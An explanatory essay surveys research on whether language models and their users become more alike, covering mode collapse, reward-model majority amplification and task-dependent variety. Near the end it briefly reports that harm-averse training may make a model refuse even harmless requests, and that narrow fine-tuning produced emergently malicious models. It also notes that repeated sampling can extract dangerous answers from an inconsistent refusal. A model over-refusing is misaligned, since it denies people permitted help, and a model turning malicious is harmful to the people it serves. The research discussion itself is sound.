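Worries about homogenisation usually combine three claims: that one model repeats itself, that different models resemble one another, and that people who use them become more alike. None of these claims implies another. The ten chatbots with one joke each, for example, repeat themselves but don't resemble one another. A chatbot's suggestions may also fail to make people more alike, because people may ignore them or may already be as alike as the suggestions would make them.

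Suppose that writers left to themselves choose equally often among 50 story ideas, so two of them share an idea 2 per cent of the time. A chatbot then suggests one of those ideas to everyone. A share $a$ of the writers adopt the suggestion and the rest choose as before. The chance that two writers share an idea becomes

$$a^2C+\frac{1-a^2}{50}$$

where $C$ is the chance that two suggestions match. It is 1 for a single chatbot with a single idea, and 0.1 if the writers are spread evenly over ten chatbots that each suggest a different idea.

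| Writers who adopt the suggestion | One chatbot, one idea | Ten chatbots, one idea each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 10.8% | 2.7% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

Every chatbot in the table has collapsed completely, but the writers hardly become more alike if only a tenth of them take the suggestion, because the chatbot makes two people match only when both follow it. A collapsed model could even make a group more varied. If everyone would have written about a shipwreck, and half of them instead take a chatbot's idea about a sea monster, the chance that two people choose the same subject falls from 100 to 50 per cent.

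### How alike are the models?

The best-known evidence for the first two claims is in *Artificial Hivemind*, the study that included the metaphors about time. Jiang and colleagues filtered about 26,000 open-ended requests for things like stories, slogans and advice from real conversations with chatbots, and named the resulting dataset Infinity-Chat. They gave 100 of the requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and report detailed results for 25 of the models.

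In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. The similarity between answers from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. Some answers were identical. Two Qwen models, asked for a motto for a page about success, wealth and self-help, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." The Qwen models share a developer, but DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which do not, also used several of the same phrases in an advertisement for phone cases.

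Schaeffer and colleagues got almost the same result for repetition within a model. When 15 mostly newer models wrote metaphors on 12 topics, the average similarity within a model was 0.805. So the measurement replicates, and the dispute is about how to interpret it. As explained earlier, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers to the same prompt pass the 0.8 threshold even when their ideas differ. Jiang and colleagues' same-prompt pairs passed it 61 per cent of the time, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. That is 1.9 or 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues decided that two ideas were different.

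Only this excess remains after the critique. It shows that models repeat ideas, but not that they do so more than people would. The baseline of different-idea pairs excludes repeated ideas by design, so human answers would probably also exceed it if some ideas came up more than once.

The evidence does not support the claim that answers about time form two clusters, river and weaver. Three clustering methods found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic in the newer answers. That range is too wide to establish how many ideas there were, but no method found only two. Labels assigned from the text are more informative. In 2,150 of the original study's answers, from 43 models, rivers appeared in 90 per cent and weaving in only 3 per cent. There were also many rare alternatives, as in the newer answers. Time was also an unusually favourable example, since its answers were among the least varied of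 the 12 topics.

Rewording the prompt may help by bringing out the rare alternatives. Jiang and colleagues had concluded from the failure of one sampling method that developers needed to change how they train models, although the paper's wording appears to have softened since. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the request, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five increased variety as measured by embeddings. With the most effective ones, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

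The gain in ideas is less certain than the gain in embedding variety. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance, and the share of answers that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues also didn't measure whether the metaphors were any good.

Neither paper includes human answers to the same requests. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) does include human answers to four other metaphor prompts, such as what it was like to live in the messiest room you have ever had. Dong and Yakura recruited 644 people, then gave three models descriptions of those people and had the models answer in their place. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group. The most varied model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached about 75 per cent of the variety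 of people writing without AI. Raising the temperature increased variety up to a point, but the only setting that increased it further made a seventh of the text gibberish.

This is better evidence that models are narrower than people, because both answered the same questions in the same short format. But the prompts favour people, who each had a different messy room to remember, while the models had only a list of traits such as age, education and native language.

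### Stories that are better one by one

Studies of a model's own text can't settle whether the people who use it write or think more alike, because they can reject or rework what it produces. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) finds that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less varied than human ideas in all five datasets it analyses. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites work by Moon and colleagues in which human essays added two to eight times as much to collective variety as GPT-4's essays did. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) notes that most of the studies it reviews compare text written only by AI with text written only by people.

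*Generative AI enhances individual creativity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an early experiment on writing with AI help. Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone, a second could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. The writers couldn't copy and paste the ideas. Nearly nine in ten of those who could request an idea asked for at least one.

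Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had received help. These are the changes relative to people who wrote alone:

| | Up to one idea | Up to five ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness (for example, how publishable the story seemed) | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories, in points out of 100 | +0.87 | +0.72 |

Help from GPT-4 made the stories better individually but more similar to each other. Writers who had scored lowest on a creativity test gained the most, and those who had scored highest gained little. The rise in similarity was small on the 100-point scale, but it was about a tenth of the 8.1-point range covered by the unaided writers' stories.

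Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using the chatbot, but if everyone uses it, readers get a narrower choice of stories. The ratings may overstate how much writers would benefit if everyone used the chatbot, because each evaluator read only six stories, two on each topic, and had little chance to tire of recurring plots.

The experiment's design probably encouraged similarity, because everyone writing on a topic got ideas from the same fixed prompt. Users who write their own requests might get more varied suggestions. Doshi and Hauser also didn't give any group ideas from a more varied source. Their experiment therefore shows that a shared source of ideas makes stories more alike, which a small book of plots might also have done, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from mode collapse.

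### Does it matter how varied the model is?

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, compared essays people wrote alone with essays they wrote with a model's help. They hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short essays on questions such as what is the most important thing students learn at school. In each of 100 sessions, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with the GPT-3 base model davinci and one with the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003. When using a model, the writer could press a key to see five possible continuations, then accept, edit or ignore them.

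Writers used the two models about equally. They accepted suggestions from around 70 per cent of their requests, and each model wrote about a third of the final text. Only text-davinci-003 made the essays significantly more alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, the main points of two essays on the same topic overlapped by an average of 0.154 when people wrote alone, 0.158 with davinci and 0.166 with text-davinci-003. Padmakumar and He traced most of the increase to the sentences the model supplied. The text people wrote themselves was as varied as before.

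So a shared assistant doesn't always have a measurable effect, and the less varied of these two models had the larger effect. This is consistent with mode collapse passing from the model into people's writing. It doesn't prove that RLHF is responsible, because the two models differed in other ways and davinci was probably not the base model for text-davinci-003. Both models are also long out of date.

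*Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined the experiments published up to May 2025. Help from AI raised the creativity of people's work by 0.27 standard deviations, a measure of how much results ordinarily vary, and lowered its diversity by 0.86 (95 per cent interval 0.40 to 1.33).

The direction of that result is more trustworthy than its size. The diversity estimate comes from only six experiments in four papers, two of them Doshi and Hauser's, and the experiments' results differ far more than chance would explain. Without one outlying experiment, the estimated loss of diversity falls to 0.66. One of the four papers also appears to compare human stories with stories that 60 models wrote on their own, so it isn't evidence about people who write with help.

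### Ideas and wording

Dong and Yakura's experiment separated help with ideas from help with wording. One group of writers saw five metaphors from GPT-4o before writing their own. Another group thought of a metaphor first and then saw five suggestions for explaining it. A third group had no AI. About half of the 644 writers were native speakers of English, and the rest had 34 other native languages among them. The table shows how close each metaphor was, on average, to the centre of its group, so a higher number means less variety:

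| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI suggests explanations | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI suggests metaphors | 0.457 | 0.451 |

AI suggestions for the metaphor made the metaphors more alike. Suggestions for the explanation had almost no effect on the metaphors, and Dong and Yakura recommend that people come up with the ideas and use AI to refine them. But suggestions for the explanation could hardly have changed the metaphors, because those writers had composed their metaphors before they saw any suggestions. When Dong and Yakura measured the metaphors and explanations together, both kinds of help made native speakers' work more alike, and help with explanations raised similarity by at least as much (0.046, compared with 0.028 for help with metaphors), so people's writing converges in whichever part the chatbot supplies.

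Without AI, non-native speakers were more varied as a group than native speakers. That advantage was 0.024 without AI and 0.006 when AI suggested the metaphors, but the difference between the two figures wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment can't show that AI reduced the advantage. If it did, that would be a loss for projects that recruit a mixed group to get a wider range of ideas. In the two AI groups, writers who used their native language with the chatbot had slightly more varied results than those who used English, but they had chosen the language themselves, so they may have differed in other ways too.

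The ratings followed roughly the same pattern as in Doshi and Hauser's experiment. AI-suggested metaphors raised ratings for aptness and explanation in both groups, and for novelty and surprise among native speakers. Novelty ratings rose most for the weakest metaphors. A writer who is short of ideas therefore has good reason to ask an AI for suggestions, even if the group ends up with fewer ideas overall.

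Wording also shows signs of converging outside experiments. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) finds that research abstracts written since language models came into use carry weaker traces of their authors' native languages. When the researchers had one model rewrite all the abstracts, the traces weakened more than they had over time. The paper treats that larger drop as an upper limit, because not every author uses a model and few have it rewrite everything. The trend over time can also have other causes, such as better translation software.

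*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human–computer interaction conference, describes work by Sourati and colleagues on 880,000 texts. They found that language models made the writing simpler and more uniform but left the core content the same. This fits the idea that people who use a chatbot mainly to polish a text lose variety mainly in style.

### How one reward can favour the majority

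Opinions could narrow through the reward model, even if it predicts annotators' choices perfectly. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators prefer an answer that takes one side of a political question and 40 per cent prefer an answer that takes the other. Reward models commonly assume that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

To predict a 60–40 split, the reward model must score the majority's answer about 0.41 higher. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the target distribution in RLHF then has odds of

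$$\frac{G(A)}{G(B)}=e^{(r_A-r_B)/\beta}=1.5^{\,1/\beta}$$

| Penalty weight β | Share of the majority's answer in the target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

At $\beta=1$, the target reproduces the division among the annotators. With a weaker penalty, it turns a modest majority into near-unanimity. This happens because one score has to represent all the annotators. It requires only that they disagree about what they want, whereas typicality bias requires them to favour familiar text.

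In practice, annotators might prefer a third answer that sets out both sides. The model could then give that answer nearly every time, like text-davinci-002's stock reply about bugs. This would still be collapse, but it wouldn't push users towards the majority's view.

Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from six leading reward models. The scores tracked people's ratings less closely when the answers were of similar quality or when the raters disagreed.

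Part of the first result is to be expected, because comparing only answers with similar ratings leaves less variation to predict, so even a good judge's scores will correlate less well. Averages can also hide disagreement. An answer that half the raters score 5 and half score 1 has the same average as one that everybody scores 3. The test suggests that reward models are less reliable on contested answers, but it doesn't show that they side with the majority.

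Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that when models amplify dominant patterns, minority groups lose the most, and that readers may in time find it harder to imagine alternatives. In the paper's experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse. When the prompt left the nurse's gender open, the model tended to write about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the story began with a male nurse, same-sex relationships became more common. This illustrates how a model can default to a stereotype, but the experiment used only one prompt and one model, and Rios-Sialer didn't test the effect on readers.

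### Do users' views narrow?

A chatbot can influence the opinions people write down. Padmakumar and He cite 2023 experiments by Jakesch and colleagues and by Bhat and colleagues in which an assistant set up to argue for one view, such as that social media is good for society, shifted the opinions its users expressed. They also cite work by Santurkar and colleagues and by Durmus and colleagues showing that models don't represent the views of different demographic groups equally.

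These findings make it plausible that assistants narrow opinion, but whether they do depends on which views they move people towards. Suppose 90 per cent of people hold one view and 10 per cent hold another. If an assistant persuades half of the minority to switch, the split becomes 95 to 5 and opinion has narrowed. If it instead persuades a fifth of the majority, the split becomes 72 to 28 and opinion is more varied. An experiment with an assistant that always argues for one side shows that persuasion is possible. To find out whether ordinary chatbots narrow opinion, you would have to compare the whole spread of views among people who use them with the spread among similar people who don't.

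Padmakumar and He's essays come closer to such a comparison, because people were answering opinion questions and the assistants had no assigned side. They used another language model to list each essay's main points, then grouped the points that were nearly the same. When people wrote with text-davinci-003, the share of distinct points was 3 to 6 percentage points lower than when people wrote alone, depending on how similar two points had to be to count as one. Readers of those essays would see a slightly narrower range of arguments. The writers' own beliefs may not have changed, since the sentences they wrote themselves were as varied as when people wrote alone.

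## When is less variety desirable?

Less variety is desirable when the answers a model stops giving are wrong, dangerous or useless, or when people who ask the same question should get the same answer. It is harmful when good answers disappear and people can't easily get them back. Many requests fall between these cases, and people can't decide how much variety those should have by measurement alone.

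A model that always gives the right answer to a sum is better than one that sometimes gives another number. Two patients with the same symptoms, history and medicines should get the same advice, even if the wording differs. Refusals of dangerous requests need to be consistent because a user can try again. If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent in 99 per cent of its answers, someone who asks 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one explanation.

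For other requests, giving the same answer every time is a failure. A simulated die that always lands on four is useless, and a child who hears a story every night wants a new one. It is harder to say how much variety is desirable on contested moral questions. A model could give different people different verdicts, in proportion to how many people hold each view, or it could give everyone the same account of the arguments.

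### What may vary in each kind of task

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2026) sorts requests into eight kinds and specifies what makes two answers functionally different to a user for each kind.

| Kind of task | Example | What may usefully vary |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | Name the largest Spanish-speaking country | Only the wording |
| Several correct answers | Name any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
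| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | The option chosen |
| Problem with one solution | Count the divisors of 196 | The method |
| Problem with many solutions | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | The solution or the method |
| Encyclopedic question | Explain why Isaac Newton is famous | The factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle | Creative elements, such as genre, tone or theme |
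| Advice or opinion | Suggest a Mother's Day gift | The viewpoint |

The same request can call for sameness in one respect and variety in another. If a student asks how many divisors 196 has, the answer should always be nine, but it helps to vary the explanation. A student who doesn't follow a solution by prime factors might understand one that lists the divisors in pairs.

The boundaries between the kinds are less clear than the table suggests. Even the example of a question with one correct answer arguably has two, because Mexico is the largest Spanish-speaking country by population and Argentina is the largest by area. Jain and colleagues accept that a request may fit several kinds or none. When they had language models sort the prompts, three commercial models matched the researchers' own sorting on 82 to 86 per cent of them, and two small open models on about half. A chatbot that applied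 the taxonomy automatically would therefore aim for the wrong kind of variety fairly often.

### Do people see the same differences?

Jain and colleagues tested their definitions of a meaningful difference on 22 annotators, who each labelled 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers as the same or different. Half of the annotators used their own judgment, and the other half saw the definition for each type of task. The study left out mathematical problems because several annotators said they couldn't follow them. The two groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90, so the definitions largely match what people notice without help.

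The researchers then gave the definitions to three language models and compared their verdicts, and those of several general measures, with the votes of the unaided group. These correlations come from the paper's results table and differ slightly from those in its introduction:

| Measure | All tasks | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, with definitions | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with definitions | 0.92 | 0.67 |
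| GPT-4o, with definitions | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Embedding distance | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Vocabulary | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| NoveltyBench's classifier | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The comparison puts embedding distance at a disadvantage. The language models gave yes-or-no answers, as the annotators did, while embedding distance is a continuous scale. A rank correlation between a continuous scale and yes-or-no votes can't exceed about 0.87, even if the scale separates the two groups perfectly. The limit is lower when most votes go the same way. If only one pair in 15 differs, a scale that ranks that pair as most different scores 0.43. Embedding distance also scored 0.43 on the 15 pairs from questions with one correct answer, so it may have ranked them perfectly. NoveltyBench's classifier gives yes-or-no answers, so its low score is better evidence that a single definition of difference works badly across tasks.

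Many people want variety in stories and poems, but the annotators agreed less about which pieces of creative writing were different than they did about any other kind of task. Two unaided annotators gave the same label 74 per cent of the time for creative writing, compared with 90 per cent overall. After correcting for chance, their agreement on creative writing was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement.

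### Does more variety mean worse answers?

Jain and colleagues argue that the trade-off researchers often describe between variety and quality may come partly from poor measurement. When they measured variety by vocabulary and quality with a general reward model, GPT-4o's more varied answers scored much worse. When they used their own definitions of variety and had language models grade each answer against a checklist written for its prompt, most of the trade-off disappeared.

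Two of their riddles show how a reward model can exaggerate the trade-off. Both got top marks on the checklist, but the reward model gave 0.07 to the one whose answer was "footsteps" and 0.92 to the one whose answer was "a map". A model that alternated between them would score about half as much as one that always told the map riddle, although a user would probably enjoy the variety.

A checklist can also miss real differences in quality. The checklist for a short love poem required only a four-line poem about love. A dull poem could pass, so the measure could hardly detect a loss of quality in that task.

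The average also hides losses in particular kinds of task. In one method they tested, Jain and colleagues had GPT-4o answer a prompt, then repeatedly asked it for another answer that differed in the appropriate way. The table compares five answers from this method with five independent samples at a temperature of 1. Quality is scored out of 5.

| Kind of task | Different answers, ordinary sampling | Different answers, repeated requests | Quality, ordinary sampling | Quality, repeated requests |
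|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 2.11 | 1.06 | 3.74 | 3.54 |
| Several correct answers | 1.50 | 5.00 | 4.65 | 4.81 |
| Random choice | 3.14 | 5.00 | 4.58 | 4.33 |
| Problem with one solution | 1.27 | 1.31 | 3.98 | 3.97 |
| Problem with many solutions | 1.30 | 2.82 | 4.66 | 4.26 |
| Encyclopedic question | 1.13 | 1.74 | 4.41 | 4.00 |
| Creative writing | 1.40 | 3.31 | 4.78 | 4.63 |
| Advice or opinion | 1.19 | 3.20 | 4.78 | 4.13 |

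Variety in creative writing more than doubled with little loss of quality, but advice got noticeably worse. Quality fell further when GPT-4o wrote all five answers in one reply, from 4.66 to 3.66 on problems with many solutions and from 4.41 to 3.39 on encyclopedic questions. Length may explain some of this, because the five answers had to share a limit of 1,024 tokens that otherwise applied to each answer.

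More variety can mean worse answers when good ones are scarce. One prompt asked how to tighten a loose door knob with a few unsuitable household objects. One answer was to turn the screws with pliers. Another was to wrap a rubber band round the base of the knob, but it included a note that this wouldn't tighten the screws, so it added variety without doing what the user asked.

The instructions told the model to vary the same features that the judges then looked for. The gains in variety therefore show that the model can follow such instructions, but users might value the results less than the judges' counts suggest.

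The row for questions with one correct answer shows that more consistent answers aren't necessarily better. Most of those questions came from a set designed to be difficult for leading models. Ordinary sampling produced about two different answers per question, which would warn a careful user that the model was unsure. In the repeated requests, GPT-4o was given its first answer and told to keep it the same. The disagreement almost disappeared, but quality didn't improve.

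### Was the lost variety worth having?

Karouzos and colleagues could tell lost errors apart from lost good answers only on tasks where answers can be checked automatically. Lake, Choi and Durrett studied questions without a single right answer in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024). They suggested that post-training often puts the variety into each answer instead of removing it. They compared the 2023 Llama 2 base model, with 7 billion parameters, to its chat version on 434 disputed yes-or-no questions and 50 other open-ended ones.

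On the disputed questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers from the same model rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model. But the chat model's answers were about eleven times as long, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.78 out of 5, compared with 2.21 for the base model's. The chat model also presented both sides more often and more consistently than the base model, which usually answered either yes or no.

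Suppose a base model and a chat model each answer the same yes-or-no question five times. The base model says yes three times and no twice, while the chat model explains both positions every time. The chat model's answers vary less, but someone who reads only one of them learns about more views than someone who reads only one of the base model's. Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional pluralism, in which different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers the range of reasonable views.

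On the open-ended questions, they also looked for useful content that the chat model had dropped. When a base-model answer contained information missing from the chat model's answer, GPT-4 usually rated the base-model answer as unhelpful. They concluded that post-training had removed little of value. But GPT-4 had also been post-trained, so its ratings may have favored the kind of answer the chat model gave.

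Merging views can also make an answer worse. One of the disputed questions was whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and an answer that treats this as an open question is less accurate than a plain no.

Another result from Lake and colleagues suggests that a model can become much more helpful without becoming as repetitive as the chat model. They gave the base model a prompt with instructions and three example answers. On the disputed questions, its helpfulness rose to 4.00 while its overlap rose only to 0.23. That is about 70 per cent of the chat model's gain in helpfulness, with about a third of its increase in overlap. The prompted answers were half as long as the chat model's, which probably explains part of the difference in overlap, since long answers on one subject tend to share more words.

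Lake and colleagues tested only small models, in English, and didn't look for views that the base model itself lacked. They also showed that a prompted base model can closely imitate the chat model. This is evidence that the base model could already produce the chat model's answers, but it doesn't show that a user of the chat model can still get the base model's other answers.

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to count variety only among outputs that met a quality standard. Each model wrote 32 programs for each of 108 programming tasks, which specified the input but not what the program should do with it. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned a result. Two valid programs counted as the same if their outputs matched on every test.

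Models trained on preferences, by DPO or reinforcement learning, scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on this measure than models with only supervised fine-tuning. But among the valid programs alone, the preference-trained models repeated themselves more. Suppose one model writes 10 valid programs out of 32, all different, and another writes 30 valid programs of 15 kinds. The second repeats itself more but supplies more usable ideas. Someone who can make many more attempts and discard the failures might still prefer the first.

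The measure is flawed because it averages over pairs of programs and counts a valid program and a broken one as different. If half of a model's 32 programs are broken and the other half are copies of one valid program, the model scores 0.52. A model whose 32 programs are all valid and split equally between two kinds gets the same score. Shypula and colleagues also define a count of distinct valid programs, which avoids this problem.

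One study used a language model to judge the quality and similarity of stories, then multiplied the dissimilarity of each pair by the quality of both stories. Two mediocre stories with a quality of 0.5 and a dissimilarity of 0.8 score 0.20, while two good stories with a quality of 0.9 and a dissimilarity of 0.4 score 0.32. Preference-trained models scored 1.54 standard deviations higher than fine-tuned ones on this measure, but their stories were 2.39 standard deviations less varied before quality was factored in. Whether useful variety rose or fell therefore depends on how much quality a reader would give up for a less predictable story.

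### Could collapse make a model safer?

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue for collapse on safety grounds in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). They consider using a language model to predict what people would write, such as the future work of AI-safety researchers. They hope this would be safer than having a model pursue its own goals, as long as it predicts people and not dangerous AI systems.

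Pre-training minimises a forward KL, which penalises implausible text only indirectly, so Hubinger and colleagues expect a pre-trained model to give some probability to text that no human would produce. If one sentence in a thousand were of this kind, a 2,000-sentence report would have about an 86 per cent chance of containing at least one. If human approval is a proxy for the probability that a person would write the text, RLHF behaves more like a reverse KL and would push the model away from such sentences. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the resulting collapse may be desirable.

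The argument supports removing unlikely and inhuman text, and a model can lose that text without losing its good alternatives. For example, a developer can discard tokens below some small probability before each draw and keep the likelier ones. A collapsed model may also predict people badly, because even if a person could plausibly give each of its answers, a hundred people wouldn't all give the same one. Raters can also approve of text that no human would write, and training on their approval could then concentrate the model on inhuman text.

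Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model trained to avoid harm may settle on refusing everything, including harmless requests. They also note that, in theory, RLHF with a KL penalty should update the pre-trained model without making it get stuck on one good answer, so a model that collapses anyway may differ from the theory in other, more dangerous ways. Later work by GX-Chen and colleagues weakens this inference by showing that the theoretical target can itself be very narrow.

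### What happens to minority answers?

Rios-Sialer argues that homogenisation should be a central concern of AI safety. Training data often underrepresent minority groups, and collapse reduces their share further. Suppose 10 per cent of people hold a view but only 5 per cent of the training text expresses it. If post-training squares the odds, as typicality bias does when its strength equals the penalty weight, the view's share falls to about 0.3 per cent. Merging the views in the base model's outputs into one answer, as Lake and colleagues describe, can't restore a view that those outputs hardly express.

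Rare cases can matter for safety as well as fairness. Rios-Sialer gives the example of autonomous vehicles, whose safety depends on how they handle unusual situations. A model that generates only typical traffic scenes would be a poor source of tests for these vehicles.

Rios-Sialer describes post-training as a deliberate attempt to make models alike in safe behaviour, which can accidentally narrow their other behaviour. Post-training also doesn't guarantee safety. In work on emergent misalignment that Rios-Sialer cites, further training on a narrow task made even post-trained models malicious in many other situations. This is a case for narrowing models selectively rather than not at all, since Rios-Sialer doesn't dispute that some outputs are dangerous.

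### Four questions about a narrowed model

These arguments suggest four questions to ask when a model has lost variety:

1. Are several answers good?
2. Were good answers among those that the model lost?
3. Can a user still get them by asking?
4. Do many people, or many samples, depend on the same model?

For a factual prompt such as the question about the largest Spanish-speaking country, the best response is one consistent answer explaining that Mexico is the largest by population and Argentina by area. A model that always says only Mexico leaves out Argentina, and users can recover that answer by asking about area only if they realise the question is ambiguous. Random alternation between the two countries would be worse, because each user would get an unexplained answer that might not fit the question they had in mind. Giving millions of people the same answer is a problem only if the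 answer is wrong, because they all get the same error.

Rios-Sialer's request for a love story about a nurse is a creative prompt with many good answers, and a model that nearly always writes about a woman who loves a man has lost some of them. A user can ask for a male nurse, and prompts that request several different stories, as in Verbalized Sampling, may bring out other alternatives. That is enough for someone who already knows what they want, so the loss looks small on the third question. It does little for readers who accept the first story, and if a great many people use the model, most of the stories they read will follow its default, so the loss looks large on the fourth question.

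A moral question, such as whether it is wrong to eat meat, has several defensible answers. If the model always defends the same one, it leaves out other good answers, and its influence grows with its number of users. If it chooses positions at random in proportion to their public support, its answers are representative overall, but each person unknowingly gets moral advice chosen by chance. A balanced account avoids both problems and omits few arguments, provided that it includes minority views, but it gives everyone the same selection and framing of the arguments. It is also useless for simulating survey respondents, because real respondents take sides.

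Merging the alternatives isn't always possible either. One prompt that Jain and colleagues used came from a parent who wanted a single name for a son and became anxious when given several. A list of ten names would be a bad reply, but the model could give each parent one name and still suggest different names to different parents.

Less variety is desirable when the missing answers are dangerous. It is good if a determined user can still get the kinds of story a model no longer offers, but developers want to prevent users from recovering instructions for making a weapon. However, measures that make a refusal hard to get around may also make it harder for a chemistry student to get a legitimate answer.

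The first two questions also depend on the comparison distribution, and choosing that distribution is partly a value judgement. Suppose that men make up 10 per cent of real nurses, 2 per cent of nurses in existing love stories, and 5 per cent of nurses in the model's stories. The model's nurses are then less varied than the profession, more varied than existing fiction, and severely collapsed compared with an even split between men and women. A novelist who wants realism, a publisher who wants stories like those that already sell, and a male nurse who rarely sees himself in fiction could each reasonably choose a different standard. Rios-Sialer proposes that the people a model affects should say which differences matter to them. If they disagree, the developer still has to decide whose standard the model's default should follow.
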